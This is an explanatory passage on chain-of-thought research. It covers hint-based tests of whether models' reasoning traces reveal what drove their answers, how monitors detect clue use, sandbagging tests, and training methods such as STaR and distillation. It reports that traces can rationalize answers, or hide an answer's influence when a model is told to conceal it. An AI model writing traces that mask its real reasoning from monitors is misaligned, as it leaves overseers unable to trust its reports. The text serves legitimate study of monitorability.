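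Intervention evaluations have to correct for the chance that the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that no one can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Researchers can only compare how often the model gives the hinted answer with and without the hint. Suppose it does so in 20 percent of runs without the hint and 80 percent with it. The hint then accounts for 60 of every 80 hinted answers, or 75 percent. If a monitor flags 60 percent of the hinted answers given with the hint present, its true positive rate is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8.

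However, *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proves that this calculation gives only an upper bound on the share of hint-caused answers the monitor catches. The 0.8 in the example is correct only if the hint caused every answer the monitor flagged. In the worst case, the monitor flagged all of the 25 percent that would have occurred anyway, and its true positive rate is (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.47. With a true negative rate of 0.9, the score could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.72, and collecting more samples wouldn't narrow the range.

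The score is meaningless if the hint has no effect, and small samples can make it look as if there is an effect when there is none. Guan and colleagues describe a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in which monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run because the model had mostly stopped responding to the hints and the score reflected noise. They now use 60 percent of the samples to choose the questions on which a hint has a real effect, and calculate the score from the remaining samples.

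A score also depends on both the model and the monitor, since a more capable monitor can extract more information from the same trace. Scores are useful for comparing models or kinds of evidence when the monitor is held fixed. OpenAI found that reading the trace worked substantially better than watching only actions and outputs in almost every setting. It later reported a decline for GPT-6 Astra on its standard evaluations of this kind, and *Astra is hard to monitor* discusses that decline.

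### Why the tests can disagree about one model

Zaman and Srivastava ran several tests on the same traces. In three small models, when a hint made the model switch its answer, at least 80 percent of the traces did not mention the hint. When the researchers replaced those traces with three dots, the answer changed more than 20 percent of the time in many settings and 60 percent of the time in one. They also trained models to unlearn single reasoning steps. For one Llama model, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. Many traces that failed the hint test therefore passed a test of whether their content affected the answer.

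These results are compatible because a model's answer can depend on its trace even when the trace doesn't mention a hint, as in the multiplication where the answer key caused an error. Bürger and colleagues found evidence for this in two small models, which sometimes gave the hinted answer only when they wrote a trace. In those cases, the model can't have chosen the answer beforehand and then justified it.

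A trace can also fail a truncation test and still be informative. Suppose a model reads a leaked answer key and writes, "The key lists 408, so I'll give 408." It could have copied the number without writing anything, so deleting the sentence doesn't change the answer. The test would classify the trace as post-hoc, but a monitor could detect from it that the model used the key.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that the result can depend on how many traces a researcher samples. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from a Gemma model mentioned the hint was close to 90 percent. They take this as further evidence that traces that omit a hint are often incomplete rather than unfaithful. Extra samples made little difference when the hints were in data tags or black squares. Even when another sample would have mentioned the hint, that doesn't help someone who relies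 on a single trace that omits it.

### What an unfaithful trace implies

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace alone isn't enough to explain a model's answer. In a faithful explanation, they say, each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the trace must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They don't require the explanation to describe every internal computation.

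The 2026 version of *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) raises the concern that people already rely on traces that nobody has tested. GPT-4o classified 21.7 percent of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning as basing a method or a safety argument on the assumption that traces reflect the model's computation. Among medical papers, the figure was 14 of 35. The breakdown by field is unreliable, since the 2025 version counted 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems and the 2026 version counted 14 of 37. The overall figure changed less, from 24.4 percent to 21.7 percent.

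In their view, how useful an unfaithful trace is depends on how it fails. A trace that rationalizes a hidden bias is misleading. If a trace gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and then uses the correct value, 13, without noting the correction, the answer is right but a reader can't trust the steps. A trace that omits a memorized shortcut is incomplete, but it can still be useful if other evidence supports it.

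METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) replies that monitoring requires much less than this. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave three models math problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. If a model then got the answer right, it had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others took work to decipher.

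METR distinguished strict faithfulness, which requires the trace to acknowledge the clue, from relaxed faithfulness, which also accepts a trace that shows every major step of working out the clue. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". A model might write that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, and then add 7 to get 23. This trace fails the strict test because it misstates the source, but passes the relaxed one because it shows all the arithmetic. Among 21,272 traces for clues that were too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed test.

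METR then gave OpenAI's o3 model the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the tested model had used a clue. o3 correctly identified 99.3 percent of the cases where the model had used one and 96.2 percent of the cases where it hadn't. Even when the clue was so simple that the tested model didn't need a trace to understand it, o3 detected its use 99 percent of the time on average. Traces that fail a strict hint test can therefore still show that a model used a hint.

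The experiment probably made detection easier than it would often be in practice. METR used an unnatural prompt to get models to rely on the clues. It also gave clues for problems the models couldn't solve without them, while the models had solved each of the other problems at least once. The detector may have been picking up on a model that struggled and then suddenly produced the right answer. A model that could have solved the problem but used the clue anyway might leave fewer signs of doing so.

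The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. METR warns against taking traces at face value, and Barez and colleagues support using them for monitoring. They disagree about how useful an unfaithful trace is when someone needs to know the reasons for an answer. Barez and colleagues consider a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification could help a doctor check that diagnosis, but it would also hide the copying, and copying could produce a wrong diagnosis for the next patient whose case only looks similar.

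## Training a model on its own successful explanations

A developer who wants a model to write out its reasoning may have thousands of questions with answers but very few worked explanations. The developer can have the model write explanations, keep those that lead to the right answer, and train the model on them. Zelikman and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 as the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), and many later methods build on it. STaR checks each explanation's final answer but does not test whether the explanation is faithful.

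### How STaR works

STaR starts with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers, and about ten examples with written rationales. The developer puts these examples in front of each question so that the model answers in the same style, a technique known as few-shot prompting. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for every question in the training set.
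2. The developer discards every rationale that led to a wrong answer.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the remaining rationales, which means continuing its training on this smaller dataset so that it becomes more likely to write text like them.
4. The fine-tuned model attempts all the questions again, and its successes become the next training set.

Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original pretrained model, because repeatedly training one copy could make it overfit to its own earlier rationales. The process ends when accuracy stops improving. According to *AdaSTaR* (2025), some later methods also restart from the original model each round, while others keep training the latest one.

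The steps approximately maximize the number of questions the model can expect to get right. Write r̂ and ŷ for the rationale and answer that the model produces, and y for the correct answer. The objective is:

J = Σ_i E[1(ŷ_i = y_i)]

The term 1(ŷ_i = y_i) equals 1 if the answer to question i is correct and 0 if it isn't, and E averages this over everything the model might write. If the model solves one question in 30 percent of attempts and another in 80 percent, J for the pair is 1.1. Training follows the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises J fastest:

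∇J = Σ_i E[1(ŷ_i = y_i) ∇log p(r̂_i, ŷ_i | x_i)]

The last term is the direction that makes this rationale and answer more probable. It is multiplied by 1 if the answer is right and by 0 if it is wrong, so wrong attempts contribute nothing to the update. Discarding them therefore has the same effect as giving right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of 0, which makes STaR a simple form of reinforcement learning on answers.

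STaR only approximates this gradient. The model picks the most probable token at each step instead of sampling, and the developer makes many training updates on one batch of rationales before collecting new ones.

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6 percent with few-shot rationales and 60.0 percent after fine-tuning on answers alone. With STaR it scored 72.5 percent, close to the 73.0 percent of a fine-tuned GPT-3 model 30 times larger. On adding two numbers of up to five digits, GPT-J scored 89.5 percent with STaR and 76.3 percent when trained without rationales. GPT-J was small even in 2022, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

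### What the filter cannot see

Suppose a model answers 100 five-choice questions. It reasons soundly on 40 and gets them right. It guesses on the other 60 and writes an unsound rationale for each. A fifth of the guesses are right by luck, so the filter keeps 12 unsound rationales along with the 40 sound ones, and 23 percent of the rationales the model trains on are unsound. With only two choices per question, 30 guesses would be right, and 43 percent of the 70 rationales kept would be unsound. If the answers were whole numbers from 0 to 999, 60 random guesses would let through an average of 0.06 unsound rationales.

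Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with a high chance of guessing correctly, such as yes-or-no decisions, "yield many poor rationales", and they leave open how to filter them out. CommonsenseQA is vulnerable too, since simple heuristics such as matching related words get about 30 percent of its questions right. One question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs up to its home. The model wrote, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree", and this rationale passes because the answer is correct.

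Giving the model more attempts weakens the filter. A model that guesses independently eight times on a five-choice question has an 83 percent chance of being right at least once. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to collect extra training data, they got more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. On addition, the written working became meaningless.

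Open-ended questions make it less likely, but still possible, that a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-J sometimes wrote far fewer steps than the reference solution. In most of those cases it had made mistakes and reached the right number by accident.

Sound rationales can also be unfaithful. In the example, the model might have chosen some of its 40 sound answers before writing anything, and the filter would not distinguish those rationales from the others. Zelikman and colleagues note that a model could select answers in a biased way while writing rationales that show no bias. They also warn that STaR amplifies any bias that helps the model match a dataset's answers.

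Twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations of correct answers, which measures only how plausible the explanations are. They were 30 percent more likely to prefer the STaR-trained model's explanations to the few-shot model's. They were also 74 percent more likely to prefer the STaR-trained model's explanations to ones written by people, but that human dataset was poor, and the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" appeared in it more than 400 times.

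### Verifiers, confidence and quiet thoughts

STaR discards wrong solutions, but *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses them to train a second model, called a verifier. The verifier is trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and learns to prefer the correct one. On a new problem, the main model writes many solutions and the verifier picks the one it rates highest. This raised accuracy by 4 to 17 percentage points over earlier methods on math and coding tests.

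However, the verifier learns from the same check that STaR uses. A math solution counts as correct if its final answer matches, and a program counts as correct if it passes its tests. An unsound solution that passes the check by luck therefore becomes an example of what the verifier should prefer. Hosseini and colleagues also used the verifier to choose which correct solutions to train the main model on, but this brought no substantial gain on the one coding task where they tried it.

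Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, use a model's wrong solutions to teach it when to doubt itself. They argue that training only on successes makes a model overconfident. They asked models whether their answers were correct and measured the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy. Their results for STaR are mixed. The gap grew from 0.093 to 0.273 for Qwen-3-4B, but shrank from 0.196 to 0.179 for Qwen-3-8B and barely changed for three Llama models. Their own method also trains the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether its solution is right, which reduced the gap for Qwen-3-8B to 0.131. This training can teach a model to report its chance of being right without teaching it to report how it reached the answer.

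Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, removed the need for questions and answers altogether. Their model reads ordinary web text and writes a short thought after every token. It then predicts the text that follows, using a learned weight to mix its predictions with and without the thought. The reward for a thought is:

reward = log p(next tokens, given this thought) − log(average p over the thoughts tried at this point)

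Suppose the model tries two thoughts at the same point. It gives the actual next words a probability of 0.4 after the first thought and 0.1 after the second. The average is 0.25, so the rewards are log(0.4/0.25) ≈ 0.47 and log(0.1/0.25) ≈ −0.92. In practice, Zelikman and colleagues dropped the negative rewards because training was more stable without them.

After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B improved from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on GSM8K and from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on CommonsenseQA, with no training on either set. The reward comes closer than STaR's filter to testing whether a thought contributes to the model's predictions, because a thought gets a higher reward only if it makes the following text easier to predict than other thoughts do. But a thought can do this without being an explanation, and some of the most useful ones were close to drafts of the words to come.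 For example, before a passage calling one part of a proof the "trickiest for students", the model wrote that it tends "to be the more difficult". The paper's ethics statement says it is impossible to know whether the written reasoning accurately represents the model's internal processing.

The thoughts may also be temporary. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) describes a follow-up method that trains the model in stages, ending with ordinary next-token prediction without written thoughts. A developer who cares only about better predictions has no reason to keep the thoughts, and removing them saves computation.

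### Explaining an answer the model has already seen

With STaR's filter, the model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong. To use those questions, Zelikman and colleagues added a step called rationalization. They mark the correct answer in the prompt, ask the model for a rationale that leads to it (an answer-conditioned rationale), and train the model on that rationale with the mark removed from the prompt.

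Adding rationales that the model wrote after being shown the correct answer raised GPT-J's score on CommonsenseQA from 68.8 to 72.5 percent, though these rationales covered only 8.5 percent of the training questions. They sped up learning on addition but made little difference on GSM8K, where accuracy went from 10.1 to 10.7 percent.

The model sometimes seemed to just copy the marked answer. In some experiments, Zelikman and colleagues left examples with marked answers in the training data so that the model would not forget how to use them. The model learned that the final answer was always the marked one. When asked where a man might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people wait for flights at airports but then answered "train station", the marked option.

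*AdaSTaR* reports that many later versions of STaR sample more attempts instead of showing the model the answer. Some 2025 methods still show it. *See, Think, Learn* (2025) does so for questions about images. The model sees the right answer in the prompt and explains why each of the other options is wrong, then later trains on those explanations with the answer removed. In *SkillFactory* (2025), a model that can't solve a problem is given the answer and told never to mention it. The prompt suggests writing "However, this does not feel right... maybe I should try again" and then reasoning toward the given answer. The developers also delete any response containing the word "hint". The training data can therefore contain expressions of doubt from a model that already had the answer.

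If developers leave help in the prompt during training, the model can come to depend on it. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a model trained with a full rationale in every prompt scored 95.2 percent on a math benchmark with the rationale and 33.6 percent without it. A model given rationales during training only after it had failed scored 38.4 percent without them. STaR avoids this dependence by removing the answer from the prompt before training, but the rationale may still have been easy to write only because the prompt had included the answer.

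### Rationales as latent-variable inference

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, derived which rationales a model should train on when the dataset contains only questions and answers. Their method, TRICE, treats the rationale as a latent variable and maximizes log p(y|x), the log-probability of the correct answer summed over all rationales. The mathematics then calls for rationales drawn from the posterior distribution, which Bayes' rule gives as:

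p(r|x,y) = p(r|x) p(y|x,r) / p(y|x)

The posterior is the probability that the model wrote rationale r, given that it arrived at answer y. Suppose the model writes rationale A in 60 percent of attempts, B in 30 percent and C in 10 percent, and only B and C lead to the correct answer. The posterior gives A no weight, B 75 percent and C 25 percent. C gets 25 percent even if its reasoning is unsound and it reached the answer by luck, because the posterior depends only on how often the model writes each rationale and whether that rationale leads to the answer.

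Sampling directly from this distribution is infeasible because it would require considering every possible rationale, so TRICE approximates it by storing one rationale for each training question. In each round, the model generates a new rationale without access to the answer. The new rationale replaces the stored one only if it leads to the correct answer. The model then trains on the stored rationales that lead to correct answers. Phan and colleagues also developed a version that learns from incorrect attempts by making them less probable.

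The analysis exposes a weakness in STaR. STaR maximizes p(y|x) rather than its logarithm, and the two gradients are related by:

∇p(y|x) = p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)

Because of the extra factor p(y|x), STaR gives a question that the model solves 1 percent of the time only a hundredth of the weight that TRICE gives it. STaR can therefore leave hard questions unsolved. With Google's PaLM 2 model on GSM8K, STaR ended training with valid rationales for 80.2 percent of the training questions, while TRICE had them for 98.8 percent. On the test questions, TRICE scored 74.7 percent and STaR 53.5 percent. A simpler method that sampled several rationales and kept the correct ones scored slightly higher than TRICE, at 77.9 percent.

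Phan and colleagues also saw correct answers with bad reasoning, but these didn't seem to stop the model from improving on most tasks. They suggest that PaLM 2 wrote better rationales than GPT-J from the start, but they did not formally evaluate the quality of the reasoning.

They also trained a separate guide model that was given the correct answer while writing rationales. In some runs, the guide learned to write almost exactly what the main model would have written without the answer, and then add the correct answer at the end, even if its reasoning had led to a different one. The guide's text diverged from what the main model would write by about 0.61 nats (a unit of information) over the whole rationale up to the final answer, and by about 42.5 nats in the answer section, so almost all the influence of the known answer was in the last few words.

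A model prompted with the answer may write rationales it would otherwise almost never write, such as one that opens with the correct result of a long calculation. Its rationales are therefore not samples from the posterior, which contains rationales in proportion to how often the model would write them without seeing the answer. TRICE uses answer-conditioned rationales only to fill its memory at the start, and replaces them as the model finds its own. STaR's rationalization step trains on them directly.

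### A controlled test of answer-conditioned rationales

The filter on correct answers doesn't separate answer-conditioned rationales from those the model wrote unaided. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the difference affects a model trained on them.

The researchers had Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, write rationales for math problems under two prompts. The answer-blind prompt contained only the problem. The answer-conditioned prompt added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept the 935 problems for which both prompts produced a rationale ending in the correct answer. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the answer-blind rationales and another on the answer-conditioned ones, using the same settings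 and showing neither copy the answer in advance.

| Test | Score after answer-blind training | Score after answer-conditioned training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science and engineering) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (olympiad-level problems) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

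The scores are averages over three training runs, and small mismatches in the last column come from rounding. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500 before this training, so the answer-blind rationales barely changed its ability, while the answer-conditioned ones reduced it substantially. On MATH-500, the loss was zero on the easiest problems and about 20 points on the two hardest levels. The AIME set has only 60 problems, but the loss there was at least 26.7 points in every run.

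Answer-conditioned rationales were usually shorter, which might have explained the result. To check, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind rationale to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, kept the correct answer, and trained on the shortened versions. The model still scored 95.0 on MATH-500, so length wasn't the cause.

#### The answer-first rate

The most visible difference between the two sets of rationales was where the answer first appeared. Lee and colleagues call a rationale answer-first if it states the final answer within the first 20 percent of its text. The answer-first rate of a set C of rationales is the share for which this is true:

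AFR(C) = (1/|C|) Σ 1[pos(c) < 0.2]

Here pos(c) is where the answer first appears in rationale c, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The rate was 26.6 percent for the answer-blind rationales and 47.4 percent for the answer-conditioned ones.

The researchers split the answer-conditioned rationales into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that didn't, and trained a separate model on each group. They also trained comparison models on the answer-blind rationales for the same two groups of problems. On MATH-500, the model trained on the early-answer rationales scored 29.8 points lower than its comparison model, and the model trained on the other rationales scored 8.6 points lower than its own. Over three runs, the gap was an average of 16.9 points larger for the early-answer group.

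They then deleted the line that first stated the answer in each rationale in the early group and trained again. The score rose from 64.2 to 88.8, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 lost points. The deleted line made up only about 1.4 percent of a typical rationale. The remaining text still came from a model that had seen the answer, so most of the harm came from stating the answer early rather than from the reasoning around it.

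#### What the trained model learned

The model trained on answer-conditioned rationales stated answers early more often than the original model did. On MATH-500, with no answer in the prompt, 48.7 percent of its traces were answer-first, compared with 38.7 percent for the original and 36.5 percent for the model trained on answer-blind rationales. Hard problems could distort this comparison, so Lee and colleagues repeated it on 387 problems that all three models solved. The rate was then 45.2 percent for the answer-conditioned model and 35.8 percent for the answer-blind model.

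Part of this gap comes from how the researchers measured it. The model with the answer-first habit wrote longer traces, so the first 20 percent of each trace covered more text. Counting answers within a fixed number of characters instead shrank the gap on problems of matched difficulty to between 2.3 and 4.4 points. The habit did transfer, but perhaps less strongly than the main figures suggest.

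The same model also gave no usable answer on 7.4 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4 percent for the answer-blind version. On problems where both gave an answer, it was 9.5 points less accurate. Its training examples were short because their writer already knew the answer. Without that knowledge, the model wrote at length and sometimes never settled on an answer.

#### Seeing the answer and being told to justify it

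The answer-conditioned prompt both showed the answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. Lee and colleagues separated these two changes by keeping the answer in the prompt and changing the instruction. When they told the model to derive the result from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, the loss on MATH-500 fell from 16.2 points to 4.3, and the answer-first rate fell to 36.0 percent. Two more neutral instructions, labeled "final-check" and "out-of-band", reduced the loss to 1.3 and 0.7 points.

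Most of the harm therefore came from asking the model to justify the answer rather than from letting it see the answer. Developers who can't avoid showing the answer can recover most of the lost accuracy just by rewording the request.

#### How far the result extends

The effect appeared in most of the other models that Lee and colleagues tested. Across eight models from four families, MATH-500 scores fell by 1.2 to 29.8 points. The drop tended to be larger in models whose answer-first rate rose more when they were shown the answer, with a correlation of 0.96. Eight is a small sample, and the researchers excluded a ninth model because both of its trained versions fell into endless loops. Scores also fell by between 9 and 10 points on two programming tests, and the harm also appeared when models trained on rationales written by a different model.

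Lee and colleagues also imitated STaR's method, in which the model sees the answer only for problems it has failed. Adding these rationales to those written without seeing the answer lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 95.2 to 91.2, and a weaker model's from 92.2 to 90.7. Zelikman and colleagues had reported gains from adding such rationales, but their model, GPT-J, had far more to learn from the extra problems. Qwen3-8B could already solve nearly all the test problems, so it learned little from the added rationales and picked up a bad habit from them.

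The answer-conditioned model did not do clearly worse than the answer-blind model on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. It scored 54.0 percent to the answer-blind model's 54.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 40.2 percent to 37.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the tests requiring little derivation. That would also fit STaR's success with rationalization on CommonsenseQA, which is multiple-choice. But Lee and colleagues trained both models on math problems, so the result doesn't show what training on answer-conditioned rationales for multiple-choice questions would do.

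### Telling the model to hide the answer

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that telling a model not to reveal the answer until the end can hide the answer's influence without removing it. This instruction is an obvious remedy if stating the answer early causes most of the problem. Reverse chain-of-thought generation means writing a reasoning trace for a question whose answer is already known. Their questions were requests people had made to chatbots, and each answer was a complete written response.

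They measured a trace's dependence on the answer in three ways:

- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the trace.
- Trajectory anchoring is how much more certain the model becomes about each next token of the trace when the answer is in its prompt. If it would otherwise be choosing evenly among four tokens and the answer narrows the choice to two, its uncertainty falls by one bit.
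- Probabilistic anchoring is how much easier the answer is to predict after reading the trace.

Telling the model to conceal the answer reduced lexical anchoring slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2 on a rescaled measure, but trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5, and to 52.7 with stronger warnings. Peng and colleagues compare this to a person who has to keep a white bear in mind in order to avoid thinking of it, though this remains a hypothesis because they did not observe such monitoring inside the model. The measurements show that a trace can contain less of the answer's wording while depending on the answer more. This is a reason for caution about prompts like the one in *SkillFactory*, where deleting every response that contains the word "hint" can remove only visible signs of the answer.

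In their alternative, the model first outlines abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5", and then expands the outline into a full trace. This reduced all three measures, and trajectory anchoring fell to 33.3.

Training on the traces hurt performance in mathematics. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 percent on AIME 2025 before training and 33.3 percent after training on ordinary answer-conditioned traces. With instructions to hide the answer, it scored 33.3 to 35.0 percent. It scored 40.0 percent with traces written from outlines, and 44.2 percent when a specially trained model wrote them.

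This is weaker evidence than the experiment by Lee and colleagues. The training data contained little competition mathematics, so training on unrelated material may have caused some of the drop, and the AIME results include no comparison with traces written without the answer. Peng and colleagues did make that comparison on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, where training on traces written without the answer led to a score of 45.2 and training on answer-conditioned traces led to 44.0. This difference is much smaller than the drop on AIME.

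### What an early answer reveals

Lee and colleagues take the early answers as a sign that the model was rationalizing, or arguing backward from a known conclusion. Their results support this, but the answer-first rate measures only where an answer appears, and faithfulness depends on how the model reached that answer.

A trace can state the answer early and still be faithful. A model asked for 17 × 24 might work out 408 in its first two lines and spend the next ten checking it. More than a quarter of the answer-blind rationales were answer-first, although the model that wrote them had not seen the answer. Traces that state the answer late may still depend on it from the beginning. Rationales in the late group lowered the score by 8.6 points, and the traces that Peng and colleagues collected under instructions to conceal depended more on the answer than ordinary traces did.

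Unlike the trained model, the model that wrote the training data had the answer in its prompt, so its trace could be post-hoc from the first line. If the trained model states a number early, it may have calculated the number in its hidden layers or guessed it. The rest of the trace might then be post-hoc, justifying the number regardless of the working, or load-bearing, correcting the number when the working gives a different result.

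Replacing the early number with a wrong one, as Lanham and colleagues did with steps in other traces, could distinguish these cases. The accuracy scores and answer positions that Lee and colleagues report show that training can teach a model the form of post-hoc reasoning, in which it states an answer and then argues for it, but they don't show whether its answers still depend on what it writes.

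A model that has learned to justify its answers instead of working them out is less accurate on hard math problems, so a developer who compares scores can notice the habit. On questions that the model can answer with little or no written reasoning, the habit might not lower accuracy, in which case test scores would not reveal it.

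## Training a model to imitate another model's reasoning

STaR trains a model on explanations it wrote itself. A developer with access to a stronger model can instead train a smaller model to imitate the stronger model's explanations. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the stronger model the teacher and the smaller one the student. The student takes less compute to run, and it can learn from solutions it couldn't have found on its own. But the teacher's explanation describes, at best, how the teacher reached its answer. The student has different weights, and it could learn to write the same explanation while reaching the answer in another way.

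### The imitation loss

In the usual procedure, as Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) describe it in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, the teacher writes a rationale and an answer for each question, and the developer keeps the examples with correct answers. Like STaR's filter, this one lets through faulty reasoning. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, checked by hand a teacher's solutions that reached correct answers to questions about dates, and found reasoning errors in 27.6 percent of them. Removing the faulty solutions made the students less accurate, apparently because it left too few examples. When the training sets were the same size, students trained on the hand-checked rationales did 5 to 8 percent better.

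The developer then trains the student on the examples that remain. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, write the student's loss, the quantity that training reduces, as two sums:

L = −Σ_t log p(r_t | x, r_<t) − Σ_k log p(y_k | x, r, y_<k)

Here p is the student's probability for a token, r_t is one token of the teacher's trace, and r_<t is the part of the trace before it. The second sum is the same calculation for the answer tokens, conditioned on the question and the whole trace. A token to which the student assigns a probability of 0.8 adds −log 0.8, or about 0.22, to the loss. If the student assigns 0.8 to each of 300 trace tokens and 3 answer tokens, the trace accounts for 99 percent of the total. A filler word such as "hmm" has the same weight in the loss as a digit on which the whole solution depends.

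Neither sum measures whether the student uses the trace. Two students could write the teacher's traces equally well, with one working out its answer from the trace and the other recognizing the answer from the question alone. If both give the correct answer a probability of 0.99, their losses are identical, so training doesn't favor the student that uses the trace. The developer gets one or the other depending on which is easier to learn. On a long calculation, it is probably easier to read the result from the last line of the trace. On a question whose wording reveals the answer, the student can answer without using the trace.

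### From short rationales to pages of reasoning

Ho and colleagues used a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to teach models with 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters. On a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, the largest student scored 5.0 percent when only told to think step by step and 33.3 percent after training on the teacher's rationales. Training on 64 different rationales for each question raised its score to 53.3 percent, compared with the teacher's 78.9. On CommonsenseQA, however, the same student did worse when trained to write a rationale first (56.8 percent) than when trained on answers alone (76.2 percent).

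Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, trained a student model to produce answers and rationales separately. One prefix on the question prompted it to give the answer, and another prompted it to write a rationale. The training loss was the loss on the answer plus a weighted loss on the rationale. On one benchmark, a 770-million-parameter student trained this way outperformed a 540-billion-parameter model. The student can answer without first writing a rationale. This saves computation, but it also means that a rationale the student writes on request can't have contributed to its answer.

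Early work judged the students' rationales by how they read. In *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2023), crowdworkers compared a student's rationales from before and after distillation and chose the one that was more coherent, more fluent and more likely to lead to the right answer. They preferred the rationales from after distillation, which shows that distillation made the rationales more plausible.

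The traces became much longer in 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, along with a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, to train a model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek also trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's traces and answers, and released them as R1-Distill. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of distillation takes little data. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 of R1's solutions, and its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 16.7 to 56.7 percent, above the 44.6 percent of OpenAI's o1-preview. The model reached a similar level when they trained fewer than 5 percent of its parameters.

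Gains of this size depend on the student and the task. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated an earlier study's mathematics experiments and added each student's score before distillation, which that study had omitted. In most configurations, distillation made the student worse. Distillation was more useful on tasks where the teachers had outscored the students by more than 30 percentage points. It consistently helped on 11 of 15 such tasks in one comparison of teachers, and on 10 in another.

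### Scrambled, swapped and corrupted traces

If a student improves because it learns the teacher's reasoning, ruining the reasoning in the training data should remove the improvement. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested this on three small students with rationales from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They varied whether the rationale came before or after the answer, and whether its words were in order. These are the students' scores on CommonsenseQA, in percent:

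| Training text | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.6 | 72.2 | 71.1 |

The students did best when the rationale came after the answer, even though they then answered each new question before they would have written any reasoning. The rationale must therefore have helped by changing the students' weights during training, rather than by helping them work through each new question. When the rationale came after the answer, the order of its words hardly mattered, and a few key words connecting the question to the answer gave the full benefit.

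Shuffling the rationales severely hurt performance when they came before the answer. A student trained this way has to write scrambled text and then answer with that text in its context. Part of the failure may be that the student loses track of what it is writing. In a related test, students trained on rationales with most of the words masked often wrote masks until they ran out of space. Still, the result shows that a rationale's content can matter a lot when the answer comes after it.

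Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found a case where it didn't. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. The teacher was the search algorithm A\*, which repeatedly explores the square with the lowest sum of the distance traveled so far and the estimated distance to the goal. Its trace lists every square it considers and every square it finishes with, so a program can check each line of a model's trace against the maze.

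A model trained on 500,000 mazes paired only with their solutions solved 10.0 percent of new mazes of the same type. A model trained with an A\* search trace before each solution solved 79.9 percent. The researchers then trained a model on mazes that each came with the trace for a different maze. It solved 83.3 percent, and none of the traces it wrote before a correct path was valid for its maze. The researchers also trained models on another type of maze and tested them on an unfamiliar type. The model trained on swapped traces solved 95.4 percent, and the one trained on correct traces solved 62.1 percent.

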